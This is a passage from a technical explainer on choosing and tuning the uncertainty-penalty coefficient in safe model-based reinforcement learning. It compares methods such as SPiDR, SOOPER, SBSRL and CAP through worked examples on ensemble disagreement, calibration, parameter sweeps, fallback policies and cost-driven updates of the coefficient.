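| Standard deviation of the means | 0.014 | 0.245 | B |
| Variance of sampled next states | 0.090 | 0.066 | A |

With κ = 1 and the largest predicted standard deviation as the uncertainty measure, the inflated cost is 1.80 for A and 1.58 for B, so a planner designed to favor low speed picks B. If the standard deviation of the means is used instead, the inflated cost is 1.51 for A and 1.75 for B, and the planner picks A.

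For a limit on expected cost, the second answer is better. The networks agree on A's average speed, and the expectation already includes the randomness around that average. On B they differ by up to 0.7, so the real average could easily be 1.8. Penalising A's randomness too would make sense if the aim were to limit the chance of a single bad episode, but the constraint in a CMDP limits only the expected cost.

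### Standard deviation or variance

Squaring the disagreement can change which of two plans gets the larger penalty, and tuning κ can't undo this because κ multiplies both penalties by the same factor. Suppose one plan has a disagreement of 0.1 at each of ten steps, and another has 0.8 at one step and none at the other nine. Adding up standard deviations gives 1.0 for the first plan and 0.8 for the second, so the first gets the larger penalty. Adding up variances gives 0.10 and 0.64, so the second does.

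The two versions also shrink at different rates. Estimation error and standard deviation typically fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, while variance falls as 1/n. With a hundred times as much data, the error is a tenth of what it was and the variance is a hundredth. A κ that was just large enough for the variance penalty at the start would then be too small by a factor of ten.

*SPiDR*'s safety proof assumes a minimum spread c among the simulators' next states because it has to bound a distance using the variance u, which is a squared distance. It uses the inequality x ≤ x²/c, which holds only when x is at least c. If the spread falls below c, the variance can no longer bound the error with the same coefficient.

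### Why κ does not carry over from one task to another

Cost and u have different units. In the example, u is in metres per second. Converting the speeds to kilometres per hour multiplies a standard deviation by 3.6 and a variance by about 13, and κ must shrink by the same factor to leave the planner's choices unchanged. If cost is a count of collisions, κ has to convert metres per second into collisions, and no general conversion exists.

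A single u can mix units. HalfCheetah's 17 state components include joint angles and joint velocities, so the norm of their standard deviations combines radians with radians per second. Joint velocities usually have larger standard deviations, so they dominate the norm whether or not they matter for the cost. Dividing each component by its spread in the training data removes the units, but it also makes u depend on which data the agent has collected. The same κ can then give a different penalty for the same standard deviations later in training. The value of u also grows with the number of components. If each has the same standard deviation, going from 4 components to 17 roughly doubles the norm and roughly quadruples the sum of variances.

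*SPiDR* used κ = 0.6 on a simulated pole-balancing task, where it kept the cost within the limit at every tested motor strength, and κ = 45 on a real race car. The second value is 75 times the first, but we can't tell from this which of the two was more cautious. Wendl and colleagues' proven coefficient avoids this problem in theory because it divides by the noise level σ, which has the same unit as u.

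Hidden states are harder still, because they have no physical unit and their scale depends on training. Ma and colleagues multiply the variance for their racing task by a constant to bring it close to the scale of the HalfCheetah estimate, so that both tasks can use similar values of κ. The text of their appendix gives this constant as 10,000, but the list of hyperparameters gives 100,000. Using the wrong one would change the effective κ by a factor of ten, which is the gap between neighbouring values in their tests of fixed coefficients. In those tests, raising κ from 0.1 to 1 on the racing task cut the violations from 149.0 to 30.3 and the return from 35.4 to 6.2.

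A second ambiguity is that the printed rule for the racing task omits κ. The cost in this task is 1 if the car skids and 0 otherwise, and a network predicts it through a logit, a score that is above zero when a skid is more likely than not. The rule sets the inflated cost to 1 whenever the logit plus u exceeds zero, so every fixed value of κ would give the same algorithm. But the reported violations range from 30.3 at κ = 1 to 184.0 at κ = 0, so the runs almost certainly used κ, most likely as a factor on u.

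Even with κ restored, this penalty works differently from the one in the theorem. Suppose the logit is −3, a predicted skid probability of about 5%. The inflated cost stays at 0 until κu passes 3, then jumps to 1. A small change in κ therefore leaves the cost unchanged at most states but switches it between 0 and 1 at a few. Since the racing task has a cost limit of 0, a single jump to 1 makes a plan infeasible.

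### Using the worst of several sampled models

A different approach dispenses with u in the safety constraint. The planner draws M complete models that fit what the agent knows, simulates the policy in each, and requires all M predicted costs to be within the limit:

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ C − Δ for m = 1, …, M.

Vignola and colleagues build their method, SBSRL, on this constraint. The small margin Δ covers the distance between the real dynamics and the closest sampled model. The samples come from the Gaussian process before it has seen any data. After each episode, the method clips them to the range that is still plausible under the updated process, so the models differ less as the agent learns.

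The formula no longer contains κ, but it still has an implicit coefficient. If the models' predicted total costs for a given policy are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, then requiring the largest of M costs to be within the limit is, on average, the same as adding a fixed multiple of τ to the mean cost.

| Models sampled (M) | Average of the largest cost, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the real cost exceeds all M |
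|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.2% |

The middle column has the same numbers as the optimizer's curse, where the best of ten noisy estimates looked better than it really was by 1.54 standard deviations. Here the planner uses the highest of ten cost estimates, so the bias favours safety. The last column is 1/(M + 1), the chance that the real model gives a higher cost than all M sampled models when all M + 1 come from the same distribution. This holds only if the policy is fixed before the models are drawn. A planner that searches for policies with a low cost in all M models will favour those whose cost the samples happen to underestimate, so some of the selection problem returns.

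The main advantage is that τ is measured in units of cost, so there is no need to convert radians to collisions, and "two standard deviations" has the same meaning on every task. τ also reflects only the disagreements between models that affect future cost. If the models differ about the position of the robot's foot but every position leads to the same future cost, τ is zero, whereas a penalty on state disagreement would still penalize the difference. The exact expression for the cost overrun also had this property, before the proof replaced it with an upper bound.

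Sampled models can also let errors cancel over an episode. Suppose the error in predicted cost has standard deviation s at each of T steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, their total has a standard deviation of s√T. If the model is consistently too low, the errors do not cancel and the total is sT. A per-step penalty with κ = 1 adds up to sT in both cases, so when the errors are independent and T is 1,000, the penalty is about 32 times the standard deviation of the total error.

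However, the implied coefficient is hard to adjust because it grows very slowly with M. Reaching two standard deviations takes about 30 models and reaching three takes about 500, and the planner has to simulate every candidate plan in each model. The coefficient also varies by chance. With five samples, there is a 3% chance that all of them lie below the mean, which makes the constraint looser than if uncertainty were ignored.

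The formal guarantee asks for far more models than anyone uses. Vignola and colleagues need enough samples for at least one to be close to the real dynamics everywhere, and their bound is

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)) ).

Here d is the number of state components, B limits how far the real dynamics may lie from the initial model, and φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness tightens. With HalfCheetah's 17 components, δ = 0.1 and B = 1, the bound is above 11,000 even with φ set to zero. With B = 2, it is about 10¹⁵. The experiments with Gaussian processes use M = 30. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

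Those experiments cover two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. With 30 samples, the cost stayed within the limit in every episode. A baseline that enforced the limit only on the Gaussian process's mean prediction, which amounts to κ = 0, exceeded the limit on both tasks. Three runs on a real race car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. There too, using the ensemble's mean cost led to higher costs during training than enforcing the limit across its members.

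The way samples are drawn could matter as much as their number. A consistent sample is one function used for the whole episode. In their main experiments, Vignola and colleagues use a scheme that needs less computation and draws a fresh error at every step, but their theory does not cover it. By the argument above, such errors partly average out, so the scheme should understate the risk from a model that is consistently wrong. Even so, it had no violations in a direct comparison on the two tasks. Drawing consistent functions from the initial process also gave none, while redrawing them from the updated process each episode gave small violations on the cart. Two small tasks can't settle whether the sampling method matters.

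### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its size matches the errors that occur. In everyday statistics, this only has to hold on average, so about 95% of errors should be within two standard deviations. The safety proofs require the errors at all states and actions to be within b standard deviations at once. A model with perfect 95% intervals fails this test because one error in twenty lies outside them, and the planner tends to choose the states and actions where that happens.

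For Gaussian processes there is a formula for a sufficient b. Vignola and colleagues use

b = B + √( 2(G + 1 + ln(d/δ)) ),

where B again bounds the distance from the initial model and G measures how much the data could have taught the model so far. With d = 17, δ = 0.1 and B = 1, b is 4.5 before any data arrive, 6.7 when G reaches 10 and 15.6 when it reaches 100. So b rises with experience, although σ should fall faster. In the previous section, an illustration of Wendl and colleagues' coefficient assumed b = 2 and gave κ ≈ 10,000. The formula's starting value of 4.5 turns that into almost 23,000.

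The formula also requires someone to supply the right kernel and the value of B. Neural ensembles have no comparable result. Wendl and colleagues report that the standard deviation across an ensemble's networks was reliable in practice, and say it can be corrected by recalibration after training, citing Kuleshov and colleagues (2018).

Recalibration compares predicted and actual errors on transitions that the model did not train on. Suppose only 40% of the errors fall within one predicted standard deviation, instead of the 68% expected under a normal distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, multiplying every predicted standard deviation by 1.9 corrects this. If they are not, the right factor differs between the 68% and 95% levels, so the general method learns a map from each stated confidence level to the observed frequency.

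Recalibrating u with a single correction factor does nothing for a cost penalty that changing κ could not, because multiplying every u by 1.9 has the same effect as multiplying κ by 1.9. It also keeps the actions in the same order of uncertainty, so if u is wrongly larger for action A than for action B, it will still be larger after recalibration. A separate factor for each state component can change the order, because it gives the components new weights.

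A single factor does give κ a more stable meaning. If the designer recalibrates after every round of training, one unit of u stands for roughly the same amount of error throughout, and κ doesn't have to compensate for an ensemble that grows overconfident. But the held-out transitions come from past policies, so an ensemble can be well calibrated on them and still be badly wrong about a new plan that leads to different situations.

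### Do the estimates track real error?

*SPiDR* reports the most direct test in this group of papers. For six simulated tasks, it trained policies in one set of simulators and ran them in a test environment with different physics. It then compared the average penalty κu along each policy's path with the measured gap between the policy's costs in the two settings. The penalty was larger than the gap on all six tasks, though only barely on the one with a walking humanoid.

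This is weaker evidence than it appears. The comparison includes κ, and any positive u passes if κ is large enough, so the test mainly shows that the chosen coefficients were large enough. It also averages over a whole policy, so it cannot show whether u was large at the states where the simulators were wrong, which is what would make one estimator better than another. Testing that would require comparing u with the prediction error on each transition, preferably at states the planner chose rather than in the training data.

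A map of the disagreement u for the pole on a cart shows that u rises with the force of the action and, for any nonzero force, peaks when the pole is close to upright. This makes sense because an upright pole is unstable, so a small difference in physics soon leads to a different outcome. On the four-legged robot, u spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped over. These observations don't measure the model's error, but they suggest that u is high in states where a mistake would have serious consequences.

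*SPiDR* also tested indirectly, on the real race car, whether it is useful for u to vary across states. If u were the same everywhere, the penalty would add the same amount to every plan of a given length, and lowering the cost limit would have the same effect. *SPiDR* therefore trained policies without the penalty, using limits of 7.5 and 0. The lower limits reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the original limit, which the penalised policies met. The solver may be partly responsible for this failure, because it could not find a policy that met the limit of 0 even in simulation.

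Uncertainty estimates from a few models are noisy. For normally distributed predictions, the variance estimated from five samples has a standard error of 71% of the true variance, and with eight samples the standard error is 53%. Averaging over many steps and components reduces this noise, which may explain why small ensembles do as well as they do. *SPiDR* varied the number of simulators from 1 to 128 on three tasks. The cost was within the limit on all three tasks once there were at least eight simulators, and adding more changed little.

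Ma and colleagues do not compare u with measured error for either of their neural estimates. In their HalfCheetah results, the penalty reduces violations, but the cost in that task is speed, so a penalty that only discouraged fast running would reduce them too.

### Models that agree and are wrong

For another action, C, all five networks in the example predict a speed of 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the real speed is 2.10. A penalty based on the variance of their means is zero for every κ. A penalty based on the largest predicted standard deviation, 0.02, would need κ = 30 to cover the error of 0.60. At that value, action A would have an inflated cost of 10.5, even though the networks' average prediction for it was right. A coefficient that large would rule out almost every other action.

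*SPiDR*'s three-state example has the same structure, because all the simulators are wrong by the same percentage point. Their disagreement is zero, so a penalty based on it would not rule out the unsafe action. The method's own u is not zero, because it is computed from sampled next states, whose variance is about 0.25 for both actions. Any κ up to 3.96 rejects the unsafe action and keeps the safe one. This u measures only the randomness of the sampled next states, not the simulators' error, and it works here as a uniform safety margin.

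Confident errors have several common causes. Networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture and most of their data, so they can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A Gaussian process can be overconfident because its kernel assumes dynamics that are too smooth. The standard squared-exponential kernel has a length scale that sets how far correlations reach. With a single observation at distance r from the point being predicted and a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.80 if the length scale equals r and 0.14 if it is ten times r. The longer length scale makes u almost six times smaller with the same data.

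Another cause is behaviour that none of the models can represent. In the simulated version of the race car task, the training simulators use a simplified model of the car, while the test environment adds tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. No setting of the randomised parameters reproduces a skidding tyre. When the range of the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 without a penalty, the real cost still exceeded the limit.

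*SPiDR* was nevertheless the only one of the four methods tested that met the limit on this task. A plausible explanation is that simulators with different throttle settings disagree most when the car is driving hard, which is also when tyre forces matter most. If so, u was large where tyre forces mattered most, but only because the throttle settings differed. The result is encouraging for practice, but nobody can count on such a coincidence in advance.

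Most of the remedies do not involve κ. A fixed margin below the limit, such as the Δ in Vignola and colleagues' constraint, gives some protection even where all the models agree. Better inputs can remove the cause of the error. On the real race car, delays in the motors and sensors mean that the latest measurement does not determine what happens next, so Vignola and colleagues gave their networks the last five measurements. In online learning, experience also corrects many confident errors, but only after the agent has reached the states where the model was wrong and incurred the cost. A rule that tunes κ from observed cost would then raise the penalty where the models disagree, but not where the error occurred, because the models agreed there.

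## How is a fixed penalty coefficient chosen?

The designer sets a fixed κ before the agent first acts and keeps it for the whole run. They can take the value from a safety proof, derive it from a confidence level, or find it by trial runs, preferably in a simulator not used in training. These methods differ mainly in what the designer has to know and when they can know it.

| Method | What the designer needs | When it is available |
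|---|---|---|
| Formula from a safety proof | Bounds on the model's error and on its effect on later cost | Rarely, and for a new robot not before real data exist |
| Confidence level | A calibrated standard deviation for the predicted cost | After some real data |
| Sweep over values | A place to run the agent with each κ and measure its cost | In simulation, before deployment; on the real system, only afterwards |
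| Held-out simulator | A second simulator that differs from the training ones roughly as reality does | Before deployment |

### Formulas and confidence levels

The formula in *SPiDR* depends on L_C, a property of the real cost value, and on the gap between the simulators and reality. Estimating either takes data from the real system. Swapping the model and reality in the proof's telescoping argument doesn't solve this problem. The designer can then compute the cost value in the bound, because it comes from the simulator, but the penalty is summed over the states that the policy visits in reality, which the designer can't simulate.

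A confidence level is easier to turn into a number, provided the uncertainty is already in units of cost. Suppose a model predicts the total cost of a plan with a known standard deviation, and its errors are normally distributed. Then κ is the number of standard deviations that gives the desired confidence. It depends on how much the 95% has to cover:

| The real cost is below the inflated cost with 95% probability for... | κ |
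|---|---|
| one plan, chosen before looking at the predictions | 1.64 |
| one such plan in each of 100 episodes | 3.29 |
| all 500 candidate plans in each of 100 episodes | 4.75 |

The last two rows divide the 5% equally among all the predictions that could fail. Covering every candidate removes the selection problem and requires only about three extra standard deviations. However, it assumes that the normal distribution is accurate for one-in-a-million events, and no robot collects enough data to check that.

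In an appendix, Wendl and colleagues handle a learned cost function by adding b standard deviations of the cost prediction to its mean. The confidence multiple b is the calibration factor from their theorem, used without unit conversion. Uncertainty about the next state still needs the theorem's much larger coefficient, because a wrong next state can affect every later cost.

Calibration also requires real transitions to compare with the predictions. If a designer has only simulators, a "95%" computed from their spread reflects only the designer's confidence in the chosen parameter ranges.

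### Sweeps need a simulator that the agent has not trained in

In a sweep, the designer trains a policy with each of several values of the penalty coefficient κ, measures each policy's cost, and keeps the smallest κ whose policy meets the cost limit. If cost is measured in the training simulators, the sweep selects κ = 0, because a policy trained without a penalty already meets the limit there. In *SPiDR*, such policies met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on both real robots. A useful sweep therefore needs a separate simulator to represent the real world.

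For most tasks, *SPiDR* builds these held-out simulators by varying a physical parameter that stayed fixed in training, such as the torso length of a walking robot or the strength of a humanoid's knee motors. For the simulated race car, it uses the model with tyre forces.

The main simulated comparison covers six tasks with five training runs each. One baseline trains in a single nominal simulator. Another uses domain randomisation (training across simulators with randomly varied physics) without a penalty. Both broke the limit on all six tasks, while *SPiDR*'s penalised policies always met it. A third baseline, RAMU, is an existing method that makes the agent's value estimates more pessimistic. It did about as well as the penalty on the four tasks from a standard robotics benchmark but broke the limit on the race car.

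A sweep on a pole-balancing task tested nine values of κ between 0 and 0.95, with several sizes of variation in the motor's strength. A κ of 0.6 worked at every size but reduced reward. Because 0.6 was chosen using the same test environments, this result doesn't independently confirm that it is safe. Independent confirmation would require a test in another simulator, with a gap that wasn't used to choose κ.

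The optimizer's curse also applies to the choice of κ. Suppose five values of κ all give a true cost one standard error above the limit. Each has a 16% chance of passing the test by measuring below the limit by chance, and if the measurement errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. Costs usually fall as κ rises, so a single pass among failures is suspicious. Retesting the chosen value with new training runs would catch most such cases.

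A second sweep on the same task used a different learning algorithm. It combined PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with a scheme that tracks the cost during an episode and penalises the reward once the cost exceeds the limit. The coefficients tested were 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 1. The policy exceeded the cost limit at 0 and met it at 1, the only value tested above 0.01. The sweep shows that the penalty works with another algorithm, but it gives little indication of how large the coefficient must be, because 0.01 and 1 differ by a factor of 100.

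The number of simulators, n, also changes u and so the effective size of κ. The appendix of *SPiDR* defines the variance by dividing by n, so on average u is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With one simulator, u is always zero and κ has no effect. With two, u averages half the true variance, and with eight it averages 88%. This may partly explain why the method needed about eight simulators to be safe. The designer should choose n before κ, and n can be generous, since using up to 32 simulators made training only marginally slower.

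The penalty can also use information that the policy never receives, such as the simulator's true positions and velocities. Because u then keeps its physical units, κ does not depend on the arbitrary scale of a learned image representation. In one experiment, a policy swung up a pole using only camera images, while the penalty was computed from the true positions and velocities. The policy met the cost limit, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

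### The procedure in *SPiDR*

For its real robots, *SPiDR* gives a three-step procedure:

1. Record u during training in simulation and average it over states, actions and time. Only the order of magnitude matters.
2. Choose a range of κ for which κu is about 1, so that the penalty is about as large as the cost, whose maximum per step is assumed to be about 1. (The printed condition is 1/u ≈ 1, but the explanation beside it makes clear that κu is meant.)
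3. Test the largest value on the real system, then lower κ until the real cost closely matches the limit.

The second step gives a high starting value. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, the cost limit is 20 and u averages 0.02 per step. The rule gives κ = 50, so a policy with average uncertainty has a total penalty of 200, ten times the limit. Even with κ = 5, the penalty alone would use up the whole limit. The agent must find much more predictable behaviour than it showed on average in training. If it can't, the inflated problem has no solution and the designer has to start with a lower κ.

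The rule also doesn't account for how far the simulators are from reality. If the designer widens the parameter ranges and u rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the rule lowers κ from 50 to 12.5, which keeps the average penalty at 1. The wider ranges can change where the penalty is largest, but not its average. The designer has to judge separately whether that average is large enough. *SPiDR* says that a large enough starting value depends on prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is.

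### Why first contact rules out learning from violations

Some systems must be safe the first time they run, for example because one fall would break the robot. *SPiDR* calls this zero-shot safety. A rule that raises κ after a violation can't provide it, because there is no real cost to learn from before the first episode. The safety of that episode therefore depends on the starting value of κ. If that value is too low, the rule corrects it only after the harm has occurred.

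Lowering κ is different, because an episode with a cost well below the limit already shows that a smaller κ may be possible. The third step of the procedure relies on this. It tunes κ by hand from the real cost, only downwards, and keeps κ fixed during each test. If the first value is safe, the early tests lose some reward but cause no violations.

The later tests are riskier. Each new κ requires a new training run in simulation, and the resulting policy can behave quite differently from the last. The measurements are also rough, because *SPiDR* evaluates each policy in only five trials on the race car and ten on the walking robot. At 95% confidence, five trials without a violation are consistent with violations in up to 45% of episodes, and ten trials with up to 26%. The constraint applies to average cost, not the share of episodes with violations, but an average over five trials is uncertain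 too. A designer who cannot accept any violation should stop tuning while the measured cost is well below the limit.

### Results on two robots

The first robot is a remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes have a higher cost, and each step outside the arena adds a cost of 1. *SPiDR* tested κ = 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, with five training runs per value. At κ = 45, the car kept its cost within the limit and still reached the goal. At κ = 0, which is plain domain randomisation, the cost was far above the limit.

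The penalised policies also earned more reward than the unpenalised ones, which drove faster and often overshot the goal. So making a policy safer with a penalty does not always reduce its reward, at least when the agent's high predicted reward comes from errors in the simulator. However, no coefficient between 0 and 45 was tested, so the smallest safe one could be far below 45.

The second robot, the four-legged Unitree Go1, follows speed and direction commands while keeping its joints away from the ends of their range. Each policy received the same command sequences. The penalised policies met the limit on the real robot with two different learning algorithms, while the unpenalised ones met it only in simulation. Both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot, so the penalty did not noticeably harm the robot's walking.

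RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, while the penalised policies completed every trial. This is weak evidence about the penalty's effect because RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, and the paper suggests that the lack of randomised physics was the main reason it failed. The unpenalised policies are a better comparison because they trained on the same kind of randomised simulators as the penalised ones.

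### How a fallback policy changes the penalty's task

In SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, κ determines when the robot switches to its cautious prior policy.

Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has already incurred a cost of 10, and the model predicts that the next action followed by the prior policy will add 8. If the uncertainty along that path sums to 3, then ignoring discounting, κ = 1 gives a total of 21 and the robot keeps exploring. With κ = 3, the total is 27 and the robot switches to the prior policy. The penalty has to cover only the error in the predicted cost, because the robot has already measured the cost it incurred.

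The selection problem is also smaller. CAP's planner searches for a plan with low predicted cost, but here the model predicts the cost of a prior policy that the agent does not change. Some selection remains, because the exploring policy can learn to reach states where the model underestimates the prior policy's cost and the test passes by mistake.

The theorem's formula gives no usable κ for the experiments. They use neural ensembles, which have no proven calibration factor. The simulated tasks are also deterministic unless someone adds noise, and without noise the formula makes κ infinite. Someone therefore has to choose κ for the simulated experiments.

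In an ablation on the cart-pole swing-up task, larger values of κ kept the cost within the limit more reliably, with little loss of reward, and smaller values gave somewhat more reward. This is the expected trade-off, but the ablation covers only one simulated task with four physical state variables.

SOOPER's exploration bonus is proportional to the same u, which adds a second coefficient to choose. Wendl and colleagues found that an intermediate value worked best on the swing-up task. The agent explored too little with a smaller bonus and earned less reward with a larger one.

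κ affects training too. When the agent practises in its model, an episode ends as soon as the test would trigger the prior policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. This teaches it to avoid the switch whenever it can do better by itself. On the swing-up and simulated race car tasks, agents that trained without these early endings incurred higher costs, while the full method called on the prior policy less and less.

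### Who chooses the penalty for the prior policy?

A fallback policy doesn't remove the need to choose κ, because the prior policy has to be safe from the start. For the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy with the penalty from *SPiDR*, so someone first had to choose a coefficient for that penalty.

An oversized coefficient does less lasting damage to reward in SOOPER, where the agent recovers lost reward by collecting data under the protection of the prior policy. In SPiDR, the designer recovers it by lowering κ and training again. On a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three prior policies that differed in caution and initial reward. The agent reached near-optimal reward from all three and stayed within the cost limit.

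The main simulated experiments cover five tasks, with five training runs each. All methods started from the same prior policies and were compared on their highest average cost at any point in training. SOOPER kept this cost within the limit on every task. It also did so when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theorem assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state.

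In a test on a real race car, the prior policy came from a physics simulator, and the agent continued to learn on the car. The controller ran at 60 steps per second, and the car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the agent ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout.

A second experiment trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded transitions from the car, with uncertainty penalties on both reward and cost. The agent again improved on this policy while staying within the limit over five runs. Because the ablation of κ covers only the simulated pole and cart, the car results can't show how much of this safety came from the penalty rather than from having a cautious policy to return to.

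### When a fixed value is a good choice

A fixed κ can be set without observing violations during the run, which is the decisive reason to use one when the agent must be safe from its first interaction with the real environment. Its assumptions are also easier to check, because an engineer can state before deployment that κ covers, say, three standard deviations of the predicted cost, and someone else can test the calibration behind that claim. A fixed κ also can't oscillate, since a bad episode doesn't change its value for the next one.

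Even with κ fixed, the penalty can adapt because u shrinks as the agent collects data. This works well if u and the model's error shrink together. In zero-shot transfer, neither changes after deployment, so a single value of κ suits that setting.

The case for a fixed coefficient is weaker when the agent keeps learning. The coefficient in Wendl and colleagues' theorem uses the calibration factor b for the last episode, because one κ must be large enough for the whole run. In the previous section's illustration, b grew by a factor of about 3.5 as the model learned, so a fixed coefficient would have to be about 3.5 times as large as the first episode requires. At that stage, u is also at its largest and the penalty is most likely to leave no feasible plan.

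The right κ can also change less predictably, for example when an ensemble grows overconfident or the designer moves to a new task, and a fixed rule doesn't correct for this. If κ becomes too small, the agent can keep exceeding the limit even though every episode's measured cost shows that it is doing so. If κ is too large, the agent can stay well below the limit for the whole run, giving up reward for safety it doesn't need.

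## How is the coefficient tuned from observed cost?

After each real episode, CAP, the method of Ma and colleagues, compares the episode's observed cost with the limit. It raises κ if the cost was above the limit and lowers κ if it was below. The designer doesn't need to know how large the model's error is or what unit u has, but the agent has to run real episodes while κ may still be wrong.

### The loop, step by step

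CAP runs the basic model-based loop (fit the model, plan, run the plan, add the data), but plans with the inflated cost c + κu. After each real episode, it also updates κ in two steps:

1. Add up the episode's real cost, J_c.
2. Replace κ with max(0, κ + α(J_c − C)), where α is a step size.

The first plan is made before any feedback, so it depends entirely on the starting value of κ. In the gridworld, Ma and colleagues start at κ = 10 and halve it until the linear program has a solution. Increasing κ never makes the limit on the inflated cost easier to meet, so the search ends within a factor of two of the largest κ for which the program has a solution. If the agent has tried each action twice in every state, for example, then u = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7. If the safest policy in the model also has a cost of 0.02 per step and the limit is 0.1, κ can be at most 0.11, and the search stops at 0.078 after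 seven halvings.

This is about as cautious as the first plan can be, but it isn't necessarily safe. In the first gridworld round, CAP's average return was higher than that of the best feasible policy, and Ma and colleagues explain that the early policies may have broken the limit. They also report no violations in any of the 100 worlds, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation unless the count leaves out the first round.

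For the larger tasks, their list of settings gives starting values instead of a search. κ starts at 1 with a step size of 0.1 on HalfCheetah, and at 0.1 with a step size of 0.01 on the racing task. The designer therefore still has to choose the starting value and the step size, and each is ten times larger on HalfCheetah than on the racing task.

The tuning of κ also depends on how CAP adds up the cost. On HalfCheetah, CAP discounts the cost with γ = 0.99. The weights sum to about 100, so a limit of 152 corresponds to a steady speed of 1.52 metres per second. The published results fit this reading, since CAP's final return of 1,456 over 1,000 steps implies a speed of about 1.5 metres per second and its final cost was 144. The first 230 steps carry 90% of the weight, so κ hardly changes if the robot speeds up late in the episode. The racing task has no discount, so its total cost is the number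 of steps with a skid.

### How the planner applies the inflated limit

Outside the gridworld, CAP plans with the constrained cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws action sequences and keeps an elite group. On the racing task, it draws 1,000 sequences of 12 steps and keeps 100 in each of ten rounds.

On HalfCheetah, the planner keeps 50 of 500 sequences. If at least 50 meet the limit on inflated cost, it keeps the 50 of those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the 50 with the lowest inflated cost. After a round of choosing by cost, the new sequences resemble the lowest-cost ones, so more of them should meet the limit. The change between the two rules is gradual. With 50 feasible sequences, both rules keep the same 50, and with 49, the planner keeps those plus the lowest-cost sequence from the rest. Reward affects the choice only when more than 50 sequences are feasible. With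 200, for example, the planner can keep the quarter with the highest reward.

Because of this fallback, the planner always returns a plan, even if no sequence meets the limit in any round. With a large κ, the sequence with the lowest inflated cost tends to be the one with the lowest uncertainty. This probably explains why the robot almost stood still when Ma and colleagues fixed κ at 10. Its cost was 5.4, compared with 52.7 for random actions.

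The method outputs the average of the last elite group, and the pseudocode doesn't check this average against the limit. If half the elite sequences steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, following the average leads straight into it. Several rounds of selection usually settle on one side, so this is less likely but still possible.

A plan also covers only 30 steps, while the limit covers the whole episode. At 1.52 metres per second, the discounted cost of 30 steps is about 40. If the planner compared that directly with 152, it would accept steady speeds of up to 5.8 metres per second. The pseudocode doesn't include a conversion, but there is one in the planner code of OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe RL algorithms that includes CAP. The code adds up the inflated cost over the planned steps without discounting, averages over several simulated runs of the same plan,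 and multiplies by 1,000 divided by the number of planned steps. For a 30-step plan the factor is 33.3, so a total inflated cost of 4.5 counts as 150.

This conversion has three consequences:

- The limit now applies to an undiscounted total. With speed as the cost, a designer who copied the value 152 into this code would hold the robot to 0.152 metres per second, a tenth of the intended speed.
- Rare costs become large. If the limit is 25 collisions per episode, a plan with one certain collision in its 30 steps counts as 33 and fails, even if the robot has had no collisions so far.
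- The planner doesn't count the cost that the robot has already incurred. A robot that has used up its whole limit by step 500 keeps planning as if the episode had just begun, whereas SOOPER's test includes the cost so far.

### Five updates by hand

Let the limit be 152, the starting value of κ be 1 and the step size α be 0.01. The episode costs below are invented.

| Episode | κ during the episode | Real cost | Cost minus 152 | Change in κ | New κ |
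|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 172 | +20 | +0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 162 | +10 | +0.10 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 142 | −10 | −0.10 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 17 | −135 | −1.35 | 0 (instead of −0.15) |
| 5 | 0 | 198 | +46 | +0.46 | 0.46 |

After episode 2, κ goes up again although the cost has fallen, because the cost is still over the limit. In episode 4 the robot trips early and lies on its back, so it incurs almost no cost. The rule uses only the cost, so it removes the whole penalty, just as it would after a very safe episode. Episode 5 runs with no penalty, and its cost exceeds the limit by 46.

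The floor at zero prevents κ from becoming negative, which would set the cost of uncertain plans below the model's prediction and so reward the plans the penalty is meant to discourage. The floor also discards the leftover −0.15, so κ is 0.46 after episode 5 instead of 0.31.

With the published step size of 0.1, this plain rule would add 2 to κ after the first episode. Ma and colleagues list Adam, which rescales each step, as the optimiser for κ, so the steps in the experiments were different.

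### Integral control under another name

Ma and colleagues call their rule a proportional-integral (PI) controller. Writing eₜ for the error J_c − C in episode t, a PI controller sets

κₜ₊₁ = κ₁ + K_P eₜ + K_I (e₁ + … + eₜ),

where κ₁ is the starting value and K_P and K_I are constants. If we apply CAP's printed rule t times and ignore the floor, we get

κₜ₊₁ = κ₁ + α (e₁ + … + eₜ).

This is integral control only, with no K_P term. The name may come from each step being proportional to the error, but in proportional control the setting itself, not its change, is proportional to the error.

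Adding a proportional term changes κ in the first three episodes of the example. With K_P = K_I = 0.01 and the same costs, κ would go to 1.40, 1.40 and 1.10 instead of 1.20, 1.30 and 1.20. The proportional term raises κ more sharply after a violation and withdraws that increase as the error shrinks. The integral term lets κ stay above its starting value once the cost has reached the limit. The proportional term also affects whether the loop oscillates.

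### The same update as a Lagrange multiplier

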